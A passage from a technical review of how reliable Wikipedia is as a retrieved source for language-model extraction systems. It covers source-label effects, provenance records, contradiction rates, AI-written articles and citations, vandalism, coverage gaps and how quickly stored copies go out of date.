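van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names and that it may decide to cite separately from producing the answer. The evidence for matching is stronger. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot tell how much the two processes overlap. They also report that the position of the answer was not among the most decisive, yet describe a cluster of effects there in the later layers. The study covers one fairly small model.

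If other models work the same way, extraction systems have a particular problem, because a search for "Bezos" returns passages that contain "Bezos". The names would match even if the passage doesn't state where he studied.

### Does the label change what the model does?

A source name in a prompt can affect the output even when the system retrieves nothing. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions. They measured quoting with the QUIP-Score, the share of 25-character sequences in the output that also occur in Wikipedia:

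$$\text{QUIP}=\frac{\text{sequences found in Wikipedia}}{\text{all sequences in the output}}$$

For ChatGPT on a set of Google questions, that instruction raised the QUIP-Score from 32.8% to 34.3% and the share of exactly correct answers from 32.9% to 34.8%. Ordinary documents from a large text collection had a QUIP-Score of about 17%. The model reproduced slightly more of Wikipedia's wording with the instruction, but most of its output was still not quoted. An answer that begins "According to Wikipedia" may therefore contain text that appears in no Wikipedia article. The models are from 2023, so the size of the effect may have changed.

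Labels also affect which of two conflicting texts a model believes. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or organisation that differed in one fact. They measured how much the probability of choosing the first table's value changed when they added source names:

$$\text{preference}=P(\text{first value}\mid\text{sources named})-P(\text{first value}\mid\text{no sources})$$

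The models did not already know the facts, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source available. Overall, they ranked government sources above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could make the models prefer it to a claim from a more credible one.

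Wikipedia was not among the sources, so its place in this ranking is unknown. If the name "Wikipedia" makes a snippet more persuasive, that would help when the search finds the right article but do harm when it finds an article about a different subject with the same name. Repetition could cause a similar problem if several retrieved pages copy the same mistake.

Naming the source of an opinion can change how a model rates it for reasons unrelated to reliability. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) collected 192,000 ratings from four models, which rated their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten descriptions of the author. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by an average of 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. In one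 case, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% because the statement didn't match the view it predicted for a Chinese author.

KDR-Agent's source labels could therefore affect its extractions, though its designers did not test this. A developer could test it by supplying either the correct article or one about a different entity with the same name, and labeling each "Wikipedia", "unknown website" or not at all.

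### What a usable record contains

Wikipedia gives each saved version of an article a revision number. Storing this number with an extracted fact lets a reader check the fact against the text the system read, even if the article has since changed. The page title alone doesn't identify the version. The next table shows a record for the Bezos triple. The document name, revision number, date and passage are invented.

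| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Triple | (Jeff Bezos, educated at, Princeton University) |
| Input document | Company profile 17, version 2 |
| Quotation from the input | "Jeff Bezos", characters 1 to 10 |
| Value in the input | None |
| Page title | Jeff Bezos |
| Revision number | 1234567890 |
| Date of retrieval | 3 December 2026 |
| Exact passage | "Bezos graduated from Princeton University." |
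| Value in the encyclopedia | Princeton University |
| Support check | Accepted by a human reviewer |

The separate value fields keep both versions when the input and Wikipedia disagree. They also show that the university in the example came only from Wikipedia, which matters if someone wants a list of facts stated in the input.

A program should fill in the source page's title and revision. It can number the snippets, have the model return only a number, and use that number to look up the page details. This prevents the model from inventing a page, though it can still choose the wrong snippet. If the system searches a downloaded copy of Wikipedia, the record should also identify that copy.

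Strauss and colleagues recommend that search systems log each query, the pages it returned, their ranking and the citations, with a stable identifier for every page. They suggest computing the identifier from the web address, which would not be enough for Wikipedia because an article's usual address stays the same when its text changes. The log is still useful for tracing errors, because it shows whether the system found a better article but did not cite it.

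Some facts will come from the model's memory, and the record needs a way to mark them. Shen and colleagues have the model write out what it recalls as a separate kind of reference, with a confidence score. They compare confidence with accuracy using a calibration error. If ten such references have a confidence of 90% and seven are correct, the gap is 20 points. The calibration error averages these gaps across confidence levels, giving more weight to levels with more references. The confidence score can help a reviewer decide what to check first, but the model's statement that it used its memory is no more proof than a citation.

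A complete source record shows where a snippet came from and makes it much easier to check whether the snippet supports the extracted fact. It cannot show whether the model used the snippet. For important items, one could test this by changing a detail in the snippet and running the system again. If a snippet mentions Princeton, for example, the test could substitute another university and check whether the output changes.

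### What is missing for extraction

Almost all of this evidence comes from question answering, including HAGRID, the tests with planted words and edited facts, the study of how Llama cites, and the experiments on memory citations and "according to" prompts. Schuster and colleagues use multiple-choice questions about tables, and Germani and Spitale use ratings of opinions. Brink and colleagues come closest to extraction, because their models name an entity described in a Wikipedia passage. No model in these studies is asked to extract records from a document with the help of a separate snippet.

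The edited-fact test would be easy to adapt to relation completion, though researchers would need to edit names as well as numbers, since Abbas and colleagues tested only numbers. The published results cover models only up to 14 billion parameters, but the test requires only the model's output, so researchers could also run it on closed frontier models.

NER needs a different test because the sentence alone can make an entity's type clear. If an edited snippet describes Amazon as a river, a model that still labels "Amazon" as an organisation in "Jeff Bezos founded Amazon" may have read the sentence correctly. The test would have to use short texts that leave the type open, such as "amazon hits record high". Researchers would also need people to judge whether the text and snippet together support each label. They could use the same judgments to measure how often entailment models make mistakes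 on extracted records.

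## How reliable is Wikipedia as the source?

An extracted record can cite the right article and report it accurately but still be false, because the article itself is wrong. A human reader may notice an odd date, follow a footnote or open a second article. Many extractors process only a single paragraph, and nobody checks their output, so errors in the paragraph can go straight into the database.

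### How often do articles contradict one another?

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for statements in English Wikipedia that conflict with another passage. They split articles into short statements that each make one claim, and sampled 700 at random. A search agent called CLAIRE then looked through the encyclopedia for conflicting evidence on each one. CLAIRE flagged 44 statements, and people confirmed 23 of them. The rate and its margin of error, at 99% confidence, are

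$$\frac{23}{700}=3.3\%,\qquad 2.576\sqrt{\frac{0.033\times0.967}{700}}=1.7\%$$

The result is a minimum, because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 statements.

When two passages disagree, the sampled one may be right and the other wrong, so the contradiction rate is not the same as the error rate. If each is equally likely to be wrong, the 23 contradictions imply errors in about 1.6% of the sampled statements. But the method cannot find a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts, so the full error rate could be much higher.

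Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as 27 February 1902, which would make him 33 or 34. An extractor that calculated Costa's birth year from the Niemeyer article would get 1906 or 1907.

Small rates add up when a record has many fields. If 3.3% of statements conflict with another passage, and the conflicts are independent, the chance that a record with ten facts contains at least one is

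$$1-(1-0.033)^{10}=29\%$$

Conflicts probably cluster in certain articles, which would lower this figure.

Semnani and colleagues also classified 331 contradictions from a separate sample of important articles. Of these, 54.7% involved numbers, and about two fifths of the numerical contradictions were off by one, often in a year. Only 6.0% were about which person, place or organisation was meant, and 2.1% were about how to categorise something. Numerical errors would seldom change an entity's type, but they matter a great deal to a system that fills in dates and quantities.

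The rates the study gives for particular subjects, such as 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics, seem to be shares of the flagged statements, because both are above the overall rate of 3.3%. They therefore don't show that history articles are less reliable than mathematics articles.

Contradictions also affect the tests researchers use to compare systems. Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, a set of questions, and 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test, conflict with another part of Wikipedia. A system can lose points on these items if it uses a different article from the one the annotators used.

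A developer could use a program such as CLAIRE to look for conflicting passages before storing a fact, but 21 of its 44 flags in a random sample were false alarms. On a harder test set, its AUROC was 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing, and every system tested often confused entities with the same name. The systems used GPT-4o and other models of its generation, so current models may do better.

### Do the references support the sentences?

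A footnote is useful only if its source supports the sentence. The largest check of this comes from Wiki Education, which brings students and academics to Wikipedia as new editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reported in January 2026 that the AI detector Pangram had flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles its participants had created since 2022. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand.

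Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist. More than two thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. These sentences may still be true, but readers cannot confirm them from the cited sources.

The staff did not report the same check on unflagged articles, so the figures don't show how much worse machine-written text is. New editors who write without a chatbot can also misread sources.

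林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that the Wikipedia entry on the beetle *Estola albosignata* had AI-written paragraphs that cited real papers in German and French. Neither paper supported the text, and the French one was about a different species. A program that checks only whether the cited source exists would have accepted both citations.

### How much of Wikipedia did language models write?

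*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (October 2024) gives an early estimate that 4.36% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated text. The detector GPTZero flagged 156 of them, or 5.36%. The researchers had set it to flag at most 1% of articles from before March 2022, and the estimate equals the difference between the two rates.

Subtracting false alarms is only half of the usual correction. If a detector flags a share *f* of all articles, wrongly flags a share *a* of human-written ones, and catches a share *s* of machine-written ones, the true share is

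$$\frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

If GPTZero caught 80% of machine-written articles, for example, the estimate would be 0.0436/0.79, or 5.5%. The second detector, Binoculars, flagged 96 articles, and GPTZero also flagged only 45 of those, so the estimate depends heavily on the detector. The flagged articles had fewer references and fewer links to other articles than new articles in general.

Wikipedia's editors have since tightened the rules on AI-generated text. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), English Wikipedia adopted a guideline in March 2026 that bans adding text from chatbots but allows AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian edition made a similar decision in May and lets editors use a model to translate if they know both languages and check the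 result.

Administrators can also delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion, under a policy described in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. A high score from an AI detector is not enough to justify this, because detectors make mistakes and people sometimes write in the same style as AI.

Warnings and training seem to reduce the amount of machine-written text that new editors add. In Wiki Education's student programme, the share of added text that the detector Pangram flagged as machine-written peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises, not live articles. But Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much machine-written text Pangram misses, so some of the fall could be due to text that is harder to detect. A ban on adding machine-written text also leaves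 older passages in place until an editor finds them.

### How model-written text returns as evidence

Suppose a language model writes a news story that gives the wrong founding year for a company. A Wikipedia editor cites the story for the year, and an extractor copies it from the Wikipedia article into a database, where another model retrieves it. Anyone who checks the year will find it on a news site, in Wikipedia and in a database, although all three come from one model's error.

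LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. Not every page on these sites is false, but a footnote citing one may not lead to any human reporting. Wiki Education also found that students' drafts triggered the AI detector because they had copied a machine-written section from an existing Wikipedia article.

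Counting how many pages agree is therefore a poor test of a fact. A system would have to trace each page to its origin and count only the independent ones. It could also look for a source published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but that does not help with recent events.

### Vandalism and deliberate changes

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so a system may read a page between an act of vandalism and its repair. Suppose vandals change an article four times a year and each change lasts six hours. The chance that a randomly timed copy contains vandalism is

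$$\frac{4\times6}{365\times24}=0.27\%$$

These numbers are invented, and the real duration varies greatly. Editors soon notice an insult at the top of a popular page, but a plausible false date in an obscure article may stay for years.

A live lookup has the same 0.27% chance of reading a bad version, but the next lookup will probably read a good one, whereas a stored bad version remains until someone replaces it. A program could avoid most short-lived vandalism by using the latest version that has stood for, say, a week, but it would also receive genuine updates a week late.

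Some people change articles to serve an interest, and their edits are harder to spot. *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (Pacifici, 2026) relays the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's investigation of one such business. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a panel at which Sage Ross, the organisation's technology chief, argued that AI has made manipulation easier, since writing in a neutral, encyclopedic tone used to take effort. Ross added that even obscure articles have become targets because chatbots pick up new edits quickly.

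An automatic extractor faces the same risk, because it may read a false statement before an editor corrects it. The risk is greater for obscure articles that few editors watch.

### Who and what is missing?

Even an accurate encyclopedia omits facts. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether search agents could find facts about politicians that are missing from Wikipedia. The test covers 400 people, half of them US legislators and half cabinet members from other countries. Zhu pooled the facts that agents had found on the web, kept those that the retrieved pages supported, and removed those already in the person's Wikipedia article.

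One agent researching Erik Solheim, a former Norwegian minister, did not find his early schooling or his work between 1985 and 1987 on Wikipedia or official sites. It later found the job, at a disability organisation, in a Norwegian encyclopedia, and the schools in a newspaper's fact box.

The next table shows results for the best model, Grok 4 Fast, in percent. A fact counts as found if the role, organisation and years are right.

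| Politicians | Starting point | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Wikipedia article | 70.3 | 89.0 | 76.8 |
| US | Name only | 69.1 | 89.8 | 76.6 |
| Other countries | Wikipedia article | 62.0 | 87.2 | 71.2 |
| Other countries | Name only | 61.4 | 86.4 | 70.8 |

Starting from the Wikipedia article made little difference to accuracy because none of the scored facts were in it. It did cut the average number of search steps from 14.5 to 11.2. Without any sources, the models scored an F1 of at most 25, so they could not have relied on memory alone. F1 for US politicians fell from 76.8 to 50.1 when the agent also had to give exact titles and months.

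The true recall is probably lower, because a fact that no agent found does not count as missing. The scores also do not measure what share of a politician's career Wikipedia omits. Zhu mentions drops of up to about 40% in F1 for politicians outside the US, but the largest drop in the agents' main results is 19%. All the agents used models from 2025.

Wikipedia's coverage also varies by language, with small Hindi and Bangla editions, and by region and gender. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, cite evidence that Wikipedia favours Western subjects, has a gender bias and underrepresents the Global South. They also had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, finding new subjects through the links in the articles it had written. Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of those subjects. Some of the rest may not deserve an article, so the figure reflects what models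 mention more than what Wikipedia should include.

Coverage also varies by field. Private companies, for example, are scarce among the Wikidata entities used for the MultiCoNER test, though many exist. A database built from Wikipedia will therefore be missing more facts about some groups than others. An analyst who uses such a database to compare politicians' university degrees across countries could mistake missing information for a real difference.

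### How quickly does a stored copy go out of date?

The answer depends on the fact. A birthplace doesn't change, but the holder of an office does. If facts of one kind stay true for an average of *T* years and change at a constant rate, the share that has changed after *t* years is

$$1-e^{-t/T}$$

If officeholders serve four years on average, a two-year-old copy of Wikipedia would list the wrong holder for 39% of posts, even if every article was correct when the copy was made. A developer can therefore look up offices and employers on the live site and take birthplaces, which don't change, from the stored copy.

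Looking up live articles makes results hard to repeat because an editor may change an article between runs, so researchers often prefer a fixed copy. Semnani and colleagues used the 1 November 2024 version of Wikipedia for all their experiments. Zhu released the web pages the agents had read, since search rankings and pages change.

Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, so a program can request the last version saved before a chosen date and repeat an experiment without storing the whole encyclopedia. Past versions also help with old documents. For a company report from 2012, the 2012 version of the article is more likely than the current one to give the company's name and chief executive at the time.

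Dated versions do not make a run fully repeatable. Wikipedia's search ranks pages as they are today, so a later run may retrieve a different article. An old version may also display the current text of any template it uses. If an administrator deletes an article, the public loses access to its history. Saving the exact passage the model read avoids these problems.

### How do other sources compare?

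The next table compares Wikipedia with the main alternatives. The figures measure different things, so they do not rank the sources by accuracy.

| Source | Accuracy | Coverage | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | At least 3.3% of statements conflict with another passage | Broad, but weaker outside the West and in small languages | Footnotes and a public revision history |
| Wikidata | Shares the errors in any statement copied from Wikipedia | More entities, but few facts about many of them | References for some statements and a public revision history |
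| Specialist databases, such as Orphanet for rare diseases | Depends on expert curators, who may lag behind research | Detailed in one field only | Depends on how each database records its sources and versions |
| Open web | About 3.7% of the facts in a check of PolitNuggets were false | Broadest | Pages change or vanish, and authors may be unknown |
| LLMpedia, from GPT-5 mini's memory | 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% undecided | Whatever the model thinks to write about | No sources for individual claims, though the prompts and checks are public |

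Wikidata stores each fact as a separate entry, which is easier to check than a paragraph. However, agreement between Wikidata and Wikipedia is weak evidence that a fact is correct, because it may have been copied from one to the other. A specialist database is a better choice for text that uses its field's vocabulary, such as medical abstracts, but it cannot identify the politicians or companies mentioned in the same text.

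The open-web figure comes from an independent check of 2,243 facts that agents had gathered about 100 politicians, which found 82 to be false. A model had already judged that the retrieved pages supported all the facts checked, so the error rate of a random web page is probably higher.

Machine-written pages are much more common on the open web than on Wikipedia. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites one estimate that AI wrote or helped to write about 35% of new English-language pages by mid-2025, and another that AI mainly wrote nearly half of a sample of English pages. It warns against treating a detector's noisy score as a definite label. In *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査 「AIだらけ」リンクトインは100万人が「スロップ」通報*, kaztaira (2026) describes a Pew Research Center study that found signs of AI in 9.4% of pages on .com sites but only 0.8% on .gov sites. An agent that prefers official sites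 would retrieve less AI-written text, though official sites can be wrong too.

LLMpedia shows what happens when the encyclopedia itself comes from a model. The 68.4% refers to subjects that Wikipedia covers. For each article, another model extracted up to ten claims and compared them with Wikipedia. Among the claims that Wikipedia could settle, nearly all were right:

$$\frac{68.4}{68.4+1.2}=98\%$$

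This figure leaves out almost a third of the claims, and nobody knows how many of those are true. The 1.2% is also uncertain, because Wikipedia contradicts itself at least 3.3% of the time, and some of the refuted claims may be correct. For subjects without a Wikipedia article, selected websites supported 57.6% of the claims.

Grokipedia, xAI's model-written encyclopedia, may not be an independent check on Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski cite a study in which its articles scored 0.46 to 0.49 on a measure of shared vocabulary with Wikipedia, compared with 0.26 for LLMpedia's. They suspect that Grokipedia partly rewrites retrieved text, but its developers have not published their method. If it does, an extractor that checks a Wikipedia fact against Grokipedia may be checking it against a paraphrase of the same article.

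### The case for Wikipedia

Wikipedia's defenders point out that few sources of its size show their mistakes so openly. Anyone can check when a sentence was added, which account added it and what source it cites, then correct it at once. Semnani and colleagues note that many of the editor-tagged contradictions collected in an earlier dataset have since disappeared. Models can help editors find contradictions faster. In one study, eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with other search tools, though every test article contained several.

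Wikipedia's leaders have also kept language models from editing articles directly. Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, quotes Jimmy Wales calling invented output "very, very bad" even in newer models. An article that people write and others can check is easier to trust than one a model writes from memory.

An automatic extractor gets little benefit from Wikipedia's footnotes and warning banners unless its developer plans for them. The opening paragraph, which most systems use, often has few footnotes because Wikipedia's style guide allows it to omit citations that appear later in the article. Plain-text versions of articles usually drop the remaining footnotes, along with the banners in which editors warn that a page lacks sources or may contain machine-written text.

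A program can keep the footnotes and send the record to a person for review if the article has a warning banner. It can also compare the extracted fact with the body of the article and with Wikidata, which takes little effort. Correcting an article does not correct records already extracted from it, so they need a separate update step. If the database stores revision numbers, a program can find the articles that have changed since extraction and reread the relevant passages.
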